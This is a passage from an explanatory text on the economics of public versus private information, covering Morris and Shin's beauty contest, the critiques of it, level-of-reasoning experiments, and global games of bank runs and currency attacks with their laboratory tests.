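| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Introducing a public signal with a precision of 1/8 raises the error by a third. The error falls as precision increases beyond that point, but it returns to its original level only when precision reaches 1/2, where players give the signal twice its best weight. In general, giving a signal twice its best weight in this model is as bad as ignoring it, because the error depends on the square of the distance from the best weight. The group is better off with the public signal if players give it less than twice its best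 weight, and worse off if they give it more.

Morris and Shin's rule of thumb for central banks and statistical offices was that when people in the market are already well informed, officials should publish more only if they can be very precise. If there is a ceiling on how precise the public signal can be, the best policy is either to reach the ceiling or to publish nothing. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly reports on its balance of trade because officials thought noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. They also suggest another drawback of publishing, which the basic model leaves out. If private research is expensive and people make little use of it, they have less reason to do it.

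### Svensson's objection

Commentators, including *The Economist*, took the result as a warning against openness. In *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con* (2006), the economist Lars Svensson replied that the same model supports the opposite conclusion, because the harmful case is unlikely. The factor of eight applies only at r = 3/4. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, private signals would have to be more than 10⅔ times as precise as the public one for the harm to occur. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any single firm or investor, and Svensson cites research by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

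Svensson also compared having a public signal with having none. The signal leaves the group better off if α is greater than β(2r − 1), which is the doubling rule in algebraic form. Since r is below 1, this threshold is always lower than β, so a public signal as precise as each private one is always worth having. A central bank could not eliminate public information entirely, so it can only choose between more of it and less.

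Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted both conclusions in their reply but pointed out that the second threshold can be high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, for example, a public signal does harm unless it is at least 90 percent as precise as the private ones. Whether a given announcement meets the threshold is therefore an empirical question.

Their more substantial reply is that the assumption of independent errors fails when a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example, there are two players and r is 1/2. Each private signal contains an error that both players share and another of the player's own. The central bank has two sources, one with the same shared error and the other with an independent error. If the two sources' errors are equally large, the bank can double the precision of its announcement by combining them. Yet the players' mean squared error is 0.389 when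 the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.347 when it publishes the independent source alone, because the combined estimate repeats an error that is already in the players' own signals.

Svensson answered in a footnote that half as much shared error would be a more sensible assumption, since that is what the bank would have if it averaged many private signals. Under that assumption, the combined estimate is much better, with a mean squared error of 0.2. The players then ignore their own signals, because the announcement already includes any information those signals could add.

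For an institution like a central bank, the original case for silence therefore looks weak. It is stronger for a poor source with a wide audience, or for one that mostly repeats what its audience already believes. Later work has strengthened the case in some settings and weakened it in others. James and Lawler (2011), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, and found that this strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusions considerably. Chan (2021), in *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed*, assumed that only some players have private signals. In that case, the group always gains more from a more precise public signal than it loses from informed players neglecting their private ones.

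### Volatility, dispersion and the group's interest

All of these welfare results depend on what counts as a loss to the group. Angeletos and Pavan measure how far public errors move the average choice, which they call volatility, and how far private errors scatter individual choices around it, which they call dispersion. If players give the public signal a weight of w, the volatility is w²/α and the dispersion is (1 − w)²/β. With both precisions equal to 1, the results are as follows:

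| r | Weight on the public signal | Volatility | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 (substitutes) | 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

(The figures for r = −1 measure choices relative to what players would choose if they knew the state.)

The extra weight on public information under complements makes the average choice more volatile, and the extra weight on private information under substitutes makes choices more dispersed. Whether the extra volatility or dispersion is wasteful depends on how much each harms the group.

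If each unit of volatility lowers the group's welfare by v and each unit of dispersion lowers it by d, the group would do best if everyone behaved as though r equaled r* = 1 − v/d. Angeletos and Pavan call r* the socially optimal degree of coordination. Players overweight the public signal if r is above r* and underweight it if r is below. In Morris and Shin's model, volatility and dispersion are equally harmful, so r* is 0 and any desire to match the others is excessive from the group's point of view.

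When firms decide how much to invest, they can instead give the public signal too little weight. Suppose each firm's return depends partly on how much other firms invest, so that r is 1/4. Angeletos and Pavan show that r* is then twice as large, because each firm ignores the benefit its investment brings to the others. If the public and private signals are equally precise, firms give the public one a weight of 0.57, when 0.67 would be best. Aggregate investment is more volatile than it would be if firms did not affect each other's returns, yet firms would gain from relying even more on the public signal, and making that signal more precise always helps them.

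Similarly, firms in some models of the business cycle want to keep their prices close to those of their competitors. But when prices differ only because firms have different information, customers buy the wrong mix of goods. This dispersion reduces welfare, so r* is higher than r and public information is beneficial. Angeletos and Pavan use this to explain why Christian Hellwig and Mauro Roca favoured openness by central banks in their work, although the firms in their models behave much like the players in Morris and Shin's beauty contest.

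### One forecast, two groups

For the growers, the result depends on who is counted in the group. If the group includes the people who buy the crop, r* equals r, so the growers' emphasis on private research is right, and more precise information of either kind raises the total benefit. If the group consists of the growers alone, r* is twice r, or −2. Their combined profit is highest when they give the public forecast a weight of 1/4, but in equilibrium they give it 1/3.

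A better forecast can then lower the growers' profits. Angeletos and Pavan thought this could happen only when r is below −1, and that better private information would always raise profits. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, found errors in the proofs. More precise public information can lower combined profits once r is below −1/2, and more precise private information can do so once r is below −1. At r = −1, a better forecast lowers profits whenever each grower's own research is more than half as precise as everything publicly known about demand. This condition is much easier to meet than the factor of eight in Morris and Shin's model. The total benefit still rises, because the buyers gain more than the growers lose.

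Ui and Yoshizawa also question the usual explanation of Morris and Shin's result. In that model, raising r strengthens each player's wish to match the others, but it also changes how much the others' choices affect a player's payoff regardless of what that player does. They trace the harm from public information to this second effect. Strengthening only the wish to match typically leads to public information always being beneficial.

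When people would make the wrong choice even if they knew the state, information can lower welfare whether it is public or private. Suppose investors earn a return of θ on each unit they invest, but more than half of that return comes at other people's expense. Better information about θ leads them to invest more exactly when investing does the most damage. Angeletos and Pavan show that both kinds of information about such a return lower welfare.

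### Who wants to match whom

Everyone in these models wants to match the average of the whole population. In practice, a firm may care mostly about its own suppliers, and a dealer about a few trading partners. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, lets each player care about particular others and, unlike Morris and Shin, counts matching as a benefit to the group. When all players have equally strong ties, public information always makes them better off, however strong the ties are, but it can do harm when a few closely linked players have many followers.

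In Murayama's example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann wants to match Bob. Suppose Bob and Carol put 95 percent of their concern on matching each other and 5 percent on the state, while Ann puts 30 percent on matching Bob and 70 percent on the state. If private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one, the public signal would get a weight of 0.05 based on precision alone. Ann gives it 0.20, and Bob and Carol each give it 0.51 because each expects the other to rely on it.

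Bob and Carol gain from the public signal because it helps them match, but Ann loses. Without it, Bob would follow his own accurate signal, and Ann could stay close to both Bob and the state by following hers. With it, Bob moves towards the noisy public signal, and Ann has to give up some accuracy to stay close to him. Her loss is smaller than Bob and Carol's combined gain, but the losses of five players like her would be larger. Murayama also shows that a player in Ann's position may withhold information to stop people like Bob from overreacting to it, even when publishing it would benefit the group.

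## How many steps ahead people think

The equilibrium weights in the previous section assume that players follow an endless series of expectations about expectations. *Level-of-reasoning* models assume instead that each player stops after a few rounds of reasoning about what the others will do.

The economist Rosemarie Nagel tested the idea in 1995 with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. First guesses in Nagel's experiment clustered around the first few of these numbers, and few were near 0.

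### From one level to the next

In Morris and Shin's model, a first-level player ignores the other players and estimates the state, weighting the two signals by precision alone. A second-level player makes the best reply to first-level players, a third-level player to second-level players, and so on.

Suppose the others put weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the public one. By the same steps as in the derivation of the equilibrium, a player's best reply gives her own private signal a weight of

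β(rk + 1 − r)/(α + β)

First-level players have k = β/(α + β). Putting that into the formula gives the second-level weight, putting the second-level weight in gives the third, and so on. With equally precise signals, the weights on the private signal are:

| Level | r = 0.5 (complements) | r = −1 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.688 |
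| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under complements, the weights approach equilibrium steadily from one side. Under substitutes, they alternate above and below it. The grower from the previous section, who estimated demand at 6 from her own research when the public forecast was 12, would plant 4.5 tonnes at the first level, above the equilibrium of 4. At the second level, she expects the others to plant too much and cuts back to 3.75. At the third, she expects them to cut back too far and plants 4.125.

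Each step of reasoning multiplies the distance from equilibrium by rβ/(α + β), which is 1/4 in the first column and −1/2 in the second. Under complements this factor is always between 0 and 1, so more reasoning brings players closer to equilibrium. Under strong substitutes, more reasoning can fail to bring them closer. With equally precise signals and r = −2, the factor is −1 and the weights alternate between 0.5 and 1 forever, and if r is lower, the swings grow with each step.

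### Followers and avoiders on two roads

The swings don't shrink in the two-road game, where each driver has to take one road or the other. Suppose again that 30 of 50 drivers took A yesterday and 20 took B, and that the radio names B as the less crowded road. A first-level driver assumes that the others will repeat yesterday's choices, so she follows the tip and takes B. A second-level driver expects everyone to take B, so she takes A. A third-level driver expects everyone to take A, so she takes B. Drivers at odd levels take B and those at even levels take A, however far ahead they think.

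If all 50 drivers are at the same level, they all take the same road and spend 100 minutes on it. If 25 are at odd levels and 25 at even levels, both roads take 60 minutes and nobody would gain by switching. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of these models, calls this kind of coordination "symmetry-breaking". The drivers are in the same position but choose differently because they think to different depths. Even an uneven mixture helps a lot. With 30 drivers at the first level, 15 at the second and 5 at the third, the split is 35:15 and the mean travel time is 66.4 minutes.

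The balance rests on mistaken beliefs, though. Drivers at every level expect a quicker trip than the 60 minutes they get, so any of them might reason differently the next day, and the mixture could change. A variant by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong is more stable, because its players realise that the others are at various lower levels. If the five third-level drivers had known that 30 others would follow the tip and only 15 would avoid it, they would have taken A and improved the split to 30:20. (Later sections cover people who follow or avoid traffic reports, and AI agents that avoid the road named in a tip.)

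### Measuring the weights

In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) had 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, play a two-person version of Morris and Shin's game. Each player got a new, randomly chosen partner every round. A computer picked a state between 50 and 450. Each player saw a private signal and a common signal shared with their partner, and knew which was which. Both signals were equally precise and within 10 of the state.

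Each player then chose a number. At r = 0.5, the payoff was 200 points minus the squared distances from the player's number to the state and to the partner's number. At r = 0.25, distance from the state counted three times as much as distance from the partner's number. Only distance from the state counted at r = 0, and only distance from the partner's number at r = 1. After each round, the players learned the state, the partner's choice and their own payoff.

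In 12 of the 18 sessions, participants played 5 rounds at r = 0 and 10 at r = 1, followed by 30 at either 0.5 or 0.25. The published version of the study added a treatment with r = 0.75. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, list the average weights on the private signal for all five values of r:

| r | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium | Measured |
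|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.24 |

As the theory predicts, people relied more on the common signal when matching mattered more, but still much less than they would in equilibrium. The average was between the first and second levels at r = 0.25 and 0.5, and close to the second at 0.75 and 1. In the 2010 data, people did not move towards equilibrium over 30 rounds of feedback at r = 0.25 or 0.5. At r = 1, however, the average weight on the private signal fell from 0.33 in the first five rounds to 0.23 in the last five. Many participants understood the basic point, since 38 percent wrote without being asked that the common signal was more informative about what others would do.

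Participants varied widely around the averages. At r = 0.5, in the sessions with the standard order of play, 26 percent of participants chose a weight within 0.02 of the first-level weight, 8 percent were that close to the second-level weight and 6 percent to the third. Another 24 percent fell between the first and second levels. Only 3 percent were at the equilibrium weight. Almost a third gave the private signal either more than half the weight or less than it gets in equilibrium, which no level of reasoning produces.

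### Mistakes about beliefs

People might also underuse a common signal because they misjudge what it reveals about others' beliefs. To test this, Cornand and Heinemann asked participants to estimate the state and then to predict their partner's estimate. If the common and private signals are equally precise, participants should give their private signal a weight of 0.5 in the first answer. The partner's estimate should likewise be half common signal and half the partner's private signal. A participant's best guess of the partner's private signal is their own estimate of the state, so their own private signal should get a weight of 0.25 in the second answer.

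In six sessions, participants answered these questions before playing any game in which matching mattered. They gave the private signal an average weight of 0.51 in the first answer, which is about right, but 0.43 in the second. They relied too heavily on their own private signal to judge what someone else believed, even though the other person had never seen it. In the other 12 sessions, participants answered the questions at the end, and the second weight was 0.28, so experience with the games had removed most of the error.

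Cornand and Heinemann then calculated how people with this error would play if they could reason without limit. For the six sessions that asked early, the calculated weights at r = 0.5 average 0.41, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium and 0.46 in the data, so the error accounts for more than half of the gap. For the sessions that asked late, the calculated weights at r = 0.5 average 0.33 and the measured ones 0.44, so the error accounts for almost none of the gap. They concluded in 2010 that there must also be another cause, such as limited reasoning. The abstract of the published version, *Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013), mentions only the mistake about others' beliefs.

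People also misjudge the state itself when one signal is more precise than the other. In the 2015 experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand, 108 participants in Lyon played the game and also estimated the state. The private signal was always within 10 of the state, while the public one was within 5, 10 or 20. The most precise public signal should have had an average weight of 0.91 in the estimates, but participants gave it 0.72. The least precise should have had 0.09, but they gave it 0.36.

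The second error carried over into the game. At r = 0.85, participants gave the least precise public signal a weight of 0.61, although its equilibrium weight is 0.39. Reasoning from a correct estimate cannot explain this, because under complements further steps raise the weight on the public signal towards equilibrium but never past it. If reasoning starts from the weight of 0.36 that participants gave the signal in their estimates, second-level play gives 0.56 and third-level play gives 0.66, and the measured weight lies between the two. The level-of-reasoning model therefore fits these choices only if it starts from participants' biased estimates.

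### Telling fewer people, or telling everyone less clearly

A central bank that wants people to rely less on its announcements could make them to only part of the public, which economists call partial publicity. It could also speak to everyone but less clearly, so that each listener hears a slightly different message, which is called partial transparency. In both cases, listeners can't be sure that others heard the same thing, so they have less reason to use the announcement to predict what others will do.

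Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, proved that telling only a share P of people the public signal has the same effect in theory as telling everyone with an added personal error of variance (s + t)(1 − P)/P, where s and t are the error variances of the private and public signals. For example, if s and t are both 1 and r is 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of 0.67 when everyone hears it clearly. The average weight falls to 0.29 if only half the people hear it, or if everyone hears it with an added personal error of variance 2. The group's expected loss is the same in these last two cases.

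Their experiment had 126 participants in groups of seven, with r = 0.85. Each group played 15 rounds with a clear public signal for everyone, 15 in which only five of the seven saw it, and 15 in which everyone saw it with a personal error. The two uninformed players had to choose the value of their private signal. In the 12 groups where the private and public signals were equally precise, the weights on the public signal were:

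| Who saw the public signal | Equilibrium | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, clearly | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Five of seven: informed players only | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Five of seven: average of all seven | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Everyone, less clearly | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both remedies brought the average weight to about the level the theory predicts. The fall was only about half as large as predicted, though, because people had already been relying on the clear signal less than they would in equilibrium. It probably also had different causes from those in the theory. Informed players should have relied less on the signal once they knew that two others had not seen it, but their weight hardly changed. The average fell because those two could not react to a signal they had not seen. Baeriswyl and Cornand also found that people who gave a clear signal a high weight when everyone saw it tended to do the same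 when only five did, which suggests that they were ignoring the two who had not seen it.

When everyone saw a less clear signal, players often chose the exact midpoint between their two signals, which was also the equilibrium. In six other groups, where the public signal was less precise and the equilibrium weight was 0.43, players chose the midpoint even more often, and the average weight was 0.47. The midpoint was probably just an easy choice when the situation was hard to think through.

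Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer partial transparency to telling only a few people, because the press would soon spread the news and because favouring some listeners is unfair. In the 12 groups, informed players earned an average of 270 points a round while the uninformed lost 75. Hüning and Meub (2016) calculate in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* that if news does spread from those who hear it first, a central bank should tell even fewer people to begin with, because they would rely more heavily on the announcement, knowing that others will learn of it later.

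The experiment does not show that either remedy makes a group better off. Its payoffs rewarded matching much more than accuracy, and average earnings were 306 points when everyone received a clear signal, but only 171 under partial publicity and 180 under partial transparency.

### What limited reasoning does to the case for silence

In Morris and Shin's model, a public signal leaves the group worse off than no signal only if players give it more than twice its best weight. Second-level players always give it less than twice, because the weight they give it is the best weight multiplied by 1 + rβ/(α + β), and r and β/(α + β) are both below 1. Cornand and Heinemann also prove that a more precise public signal always helps second-level players, as well as any mixture of first-level and second-level players.

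In the previous section's example with r = 3/4, introducing a public signal one-eighth as precise as the private ones raised the mean squared error from 1.00 to 1.33 in equilibrium. With second-level players the error instead falls to 0.94, and with third-level players it rises slightly, to 1.03. Third-level players respond to others who already give the public signal extra weight, so they can end up giving it more than double the weight its precision justifies. But the signal can make them worse off only if private signals are more than about 1.6 times as precise as the public one. Lars Svensson's objection that central banks usually know more than individual investors is therefore even stronger when people reason only a few steps ahead.

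Real groups include people who reason at many levels, and some whose weights don't match any level. When Cornand and Heinemann put the measured mixture of weights into the model, more precise public information improved welfare in every case they calculated. But this was largely due to the participants whose weights don't match any level. Without them, more precise public information could reduce welfare when r was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one.

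Limited reasoning also weakens the case for giving the public signal to only some people. In equilibrium, doing so can be best even when the public signal is more precise than the private ones. With second-level players, it is best to tell everyone unless the public signal is less than about three-quarters as precise as the private ones. The case for silence still holds under limited reasoning in James and Lawler's model, where the central bank can act on the economy directly.

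When the group benefits from matching, private information may do more harm than public information. Second-level players rely too much on their private signals, and even more so when those signals are more precise. In the Strasbourg experiment at r = 1, where private signals were useless for matching, pairs who saw only a common signal earned an average of 92 points out of 100. Pairs who also saw private signals earned 77 if they played this version early in the experiment and 88 if they played it last, so people learned to mostly ignore the private signals.

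These results assume that people judge precision correctly, but participants in Lyon did not. They gave the least precise public signal a weight of 0.61 at r = 0.85. Someone who always gave it that weight would have a mean squared error of about 55, compared with 33 for someone who ignored it. Cornand and Heinemann acknowledge that public information may reduce welfare in this situation. Morris and Shin were worried about imprecise public signals, and these can therefore do harm even if people think only a step or two ahead.

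### Do the data reveal reasoning?

A measured weight close to the second-level prediction doesn't prove that anyone reasoned in two steps. If levels described how people think, the same people should stay at roughly the same level from one task to the next. In Baeriswyl and Cornand's groups with equally precise signals, the average weight fits the second level best when everyone sees a clear public signal. When the signal is less clear, the average weight fits the third level or any higher one, up to full equilibrium. But people probably don't think further ahead when the task gets more confusing. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2014), in *Level-k reasoning in a generalized beauty contest*, found that level-k models predict behaviour well when everyone has the same information and matching matters a lot. The models predict much less well when either condition weakens, as the first does in Morris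 and Shin's model, which always includes private information.

Other accounts can produce similar numbers. Suppose people reason all the way to equilibrium but act as though matching mattered only half as much as it does. At r = 0.5, they would give the private signal a weight of 0.43, which is closer to the measured 0.44 than the second-level prediction of 0.38 is. This account also does better at r = 0.25, but worse at 0.75 and 1. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, suggest that people may suspect others of choosing at random. In their experiment, participants first chose how much matching would count in their own payoff. Most favoured matching when they had a public signal, except when private information was much more precise. Doubts about other people's choices can explain this exception, which full rationality cannot.

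Coordination games do not separate these explanations well, because limited reasoning and a weak response to other people both produce weights between the first level and equilibrium. A game with substitutes would separate them better. At r = −1, people who respond too weakly to others should give their private signals a weight between 1/2 (the first level) and 2/3 (equilibrium), whereas second-level players should give them a weight of 3/4.

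## When shared information allows several outcomes, as in bank runs

In the last two sections, players chose a number, and a public signal moved that number up or down. A depositor who hears bad news about a bank can only leave the money there or take it out. When people face a choice like this, public information can leave two very different outcomes possible, and the facts about the bank may not determine which one occurs.

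### One bank, two equilibria

Suppose a bank has two depositors, and let the state θ be its health. A depositor who runs gets 0. One who stays gets θ if the other stays too, and θ − 1 if the other runs. These payoffs come from an example in *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026).

If θ is above 1, staying is better whatever the other depositor does, and if θ is below 0, running is better. Between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the other depositor does. At θ = 0.4, for example, staying pays 0.4 if the other stays and −0.6 if the other runs. Both staying and both running are equilibria, although both depositors would be better off if they both stayed. If θ is common knowledge, the depositors cannot infer from the bank's health which equilibrium to expect.

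Currency attacks have the same structure. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998), a government fixes its exchange rate, and speculators can pay a cost to bet against it. A very weak currency falls even if nobody attacks, and a strong one isn't worth attacking. In the middle range, which Morris and Shin call "ripe for attack", the government gives up the fixed rate only if enough speculators attack, so each should attack if the others do and refrain if they don't.

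A model with two equilibria cannot explain the timing of a crisis. Morris and Shin note that the currencies in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis.

### How small private errors leave one equilibrium

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty can reduce several possible outcomes to one. They studied what they called *global games*, in which payoffs depend on a state that each player observes with their own small error.

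In the bank example, suppose θ could lie anywhere in a wide range, with all values equally likely. Each depositor sees θ plus a private error, which is equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. A depositor's best estimate of θ is then her own signal, and the other's signal is as likely to be above hers as below it. One can now rule out choices round by round:

1. A depositor with a signal below 0 runs, because she expects staying to pay less than 0 even if the other stays.
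2. A depositor with a signal of exactly 0 thinks there is a one-half chance that the other's signal is below 0, in which case the other runs. Staying therefore pays her at most 0 − 0.5, so she runs too. With a slightly higher signal, she expects a little more from the bank and is a little less worried about the other, but running is still better for all signals up to 0.107.
3. A depositor with a signal of 0.107 now thinks there is a one-half chance that the other's signal is below 0.107 and that the other runs. Staying pays her at most 0.107 − 0.5. Repeating the calculation shows that everyone with a signal up to 0.186 runs.
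4. The next three rounds extend the range to 0.245, 0.292 and 0.330. The process slows down but doesn't stop until it reaches 0.5, where staying pays 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The same reasoning works starting from high signals. Everyone with a signal above 1 stays, so a depositor with a signal of 1 expects at least 1 − 0.5 from staying. Repeating the argument shows that depositors stay at signals above 0.893, then 0.814, and eventually 0.5. The only equilibrium is therefore to run when the signal is below 0.5 and stay when it is above.

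Two depositors who both have a signal of 0.4 will run, even though each knows that θ is at least 0.3 and that the bank is therefore healthy enough for both to gain by staying. Each has to allow that the other's signal might be as low as 0.2, and that someone with a signal of 0.2 would have to allow for one as low as 0. The chain of doubts is the same as in the example of the toy sailing boat. Morris and Shin similarly conclude that speculators may attack even though they all know that the economy is sound, because they are unsure what the others know.

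The size of the errors does not affect the threshold in this example, but people need more steps of reasoning to find it when the errors are smaller. If the errors were a tenth as large, the second step would establish only that people with signals up to about 0.016 run. The experiments in the previous section suggest that people stop after a few steps.

A simpler way to find the 0.5 threshold is to assume that a depositor thinks the other is equally likely to run or stay. With many players, the corresponding assumption is that the share of others who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In equilibrium, a speculator whose signal is exactly at the threshold believes this when errors are very small, because she cannot tell how her signal ranks among the others. If an attack needs 60 percent of speculators to succeed, she gives it a 40 percent chance.

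In Morris and Shin's model, the threshold is then the state at which (1 − a)R = t, where a is the share of speculators needed to break the peg, R is the gain from a successful attack and t is the cost of attacking. Because there is only one threshold, the model can predict the effects of a policy. Raising t, for example, makes attacks happen in fewer states.

### When a public signal brings several equilibria back

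The depositors in this argument had only their own signals. The result can fail to hold if they also see a sufficiently precise public signal. To see how precise it has to be, suppose a bank has very many depositors and fails if the share who run is at least θ. Each depositor runs if she thinks the bank is more likely than not to fail. As in Morris and Shin's 2002 model, she sees a public signal y with precision α and a private signal x with precision β, both with normally distributed errors.

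1. Suppose depositors run when their private signals are below some cutoff k. In state θ, the share who run is Φ(√β(k − θ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
2. Let θ* be the healthiest state in which the bank fails. There, the share who run is exactly θ*, so k = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β.
3. A depositor with a private signal of k must be undecided, so her best estimate of the bank's health must equal θ*. Weighting her signals by precision gives (αy + βk)/(α + β) = θ*.
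4. Combining the last two equations gives α(θ* − y) = √β Φ⁻¹(θ*).

Each solution for θ* is an equilibrium. As θ* rises, the left side of the last equation rises at the rate α, while the right side rises at a rate of at least √(2π) × √β. If α is no more than √(2π) × √β, or about 2.5 times the square root of β, the equation has only one solution for any value of the public signal y. If α is larger, it has three solutions for some values of y. Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, credits Morris and Shin (1999) and Christian Hellwig (2002) with a condition of this type.

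Suppose private signals have a standard error of 0.1, so that β is 100. The limit for α is then about 25, which corresponds to a public signal with a standard error of 0.2. If α is 40 and the public signal is 0.5, there are three equilibria. The bank fails only if its health is below about 0.03 in the first, 0.5 in the second, and 0.97 in the third.

In the last of these equilibria, depositors run unless their private signals are above about 1.16. A depositor with exactly that signal has good news of her own, but she knows that everyone has seen a public signal of 0.5. She concludes that her own signal is probably too high and that most of the others have seen lower ones, so she expects nearly all of them to run. Without the public signal, she would have thought her signal as likely to be below another depositor's as above it. The argument for a single equilibrium depends on that belief.

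Because of the square root, private signals must become four times as precise to offset a public signal that becomes twice as precise. If public precision α is 20 and private precision β is 100, α is below its limit of 25 and there is one equilibrium. If both signals become four times as precise, α rises to 80 but the limit rises only to 50, and several equilibria can return.

Critics have pointed out that market prices, which are public signals that traders themselves produce, can restore multiple equilibria, as Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*. They also list the criticism that comparisons of signal precision are hard to apply when nobody can say what the noisy signals are in real life.

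### Currency attacks in the laboratory

If several equilibria make crises unpredictable, groups whose members all see the state should behave more erratically than groups whose members receive private signals. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this with students in Frankfurt and Barcelona in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002) and published the final results as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

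Fifteen people took part in each session. In each of 16 rounds, they made ten choices between options A and B. Option A always paid a safe amount, which was 20 for half of the rounds and 50 for the other half. Option B, which represented attacking a currency, paid a randomly drawn number Y between 10 and 90, but only if enough people chose it. A higher Y represented a weaker currency, so fewer people were needed. In most sessions, B required ten people when Y was 40, five when Y was 60 and only one when Y was 76 or more. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in the others each person saw a private signal within 10 of Y.

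When everyone sees Y and the safe amount is 20, there are two equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76. People in both kinds of session still quickly settled on a simple rule, choosing B whenever Y or their hint was above some threshold. The table compares the average thresholds Heinemann reports with the theory's predictions. For the sessions in which everyone saw Y, the prediction is the threshold that would remain if people instead had private hints with almost no error.

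| Safe amount | People needed for B at Y = 40 | Public: predicted | Public: measured | Private: predicted | Private: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 6 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

Public information made people more willing to attack. After controlling for other differences between sessions, Heinemann finds that thresholds were 3.6 points lower when everyone saw Y, a small difference on an 80-point scale. This result conflicts with the theory in one respect, because seeing Y exactly is like having a private signal with almost no error, and smaller errors should make attacks less likely.

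Attacks were no harder to predict when everyone saw Y than when players got private hints. Thresholds varied about as much from group to group in both kinds of session, and within a group, success was more predictable when everyone saw Y. In 24 of 26 cases where everyone saw Y, Heinemann and colleagues could find a value of Y below which every attack failed and above which every attack succeeded. They could do so in only 9 of 24 cases with private hints, largely because the hints were random.

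The order in which groups played with different safe amounts, an apparently irrelevant detail, mattered more than whether information was public. When the safe amount was 20, thresholds were about 5 points lower in groups that had already played with a safe amount of 50. One explanation the researchers suggest is that groups found it easier to coordinate successfully at the higher values of Y, and that people who had succeeded together trusted each other more afterwards.

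The theory therefore predicts the direction of most changes, such as thresholds rising when the safe amount rises or B needs more people, but usually not the exact threshold. When everyone saw Y, thresholds lay between the predicted threshold and the safe amount, the threshold that would earn the group the most. People behaved roughly as if each of the others had a two-thirds chance of choosing B, although the researchers arrived at that figure only after seeing the data. In two longer sessions with private hints, people did not move closer to equilibrium over 40 rounds, and Heinemann points out that they all earned more by staying away from it.

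*An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) compares the global-game prediction with that of a simpler model, in which each player considers every share of the others equally likely to act and chooses the best response. The two predict the same threshold if all players have the same payoffs, but can diverge when payoffs differ. In the experiment, the simpler model predicted individual choices better. The theory's success in other experiments may therefore owe little to round-by-round elimination of strategies.

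### A public hint alongside a private one

Real speculators have both public and private information. Cornand adapted the experiment to study this in *Speculative Attack and Informational Structure* (2004, final version 2006). Twelve groups of 15 students in Lyon played the harder version of the game, where B needed ten people at Y = 40. Nobody saw Y. In six groups, each person received one private hint and one public hint, which everyone in the group saw. In the other six, both hints were public. All hints were within 10 of Y.

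A private hint and a public one were equally good evidence about Y, but the public hint influenced people's choices more in 9 of 12 cases. This fits the theory, which predicts that people give public information extra weight when they want to match each other. When both hints were public, neither had consistently more influence.

| | Safe amount 20 | Safe amount 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold for success, two public hints | 36.4 | 54.9 |
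| Average threshold for success, one public and one private | 41.3 | 56.4 |
| Range of Y with mixed results, two public hints | 6.3 | 15.2 |
| Range of Y with mixed results, one public and one private | 3.5 | 7.7 |

When one hint was private, attacks were somewhat less likely to succeed, and the range of states in which some attacks succeeded and others failed was narrower. Cornand argues that a single public hint gave people one obvious number to focus on, and advises central banks to make one clear announcement instead of several. But the evidence that outcomes were more predictable is weak, because the difference in ranges was barely significant and much of it came from three groups that began with a safe amount of 50. As in the earlier experiment, the order of play affected thresholds more than the type of information did.

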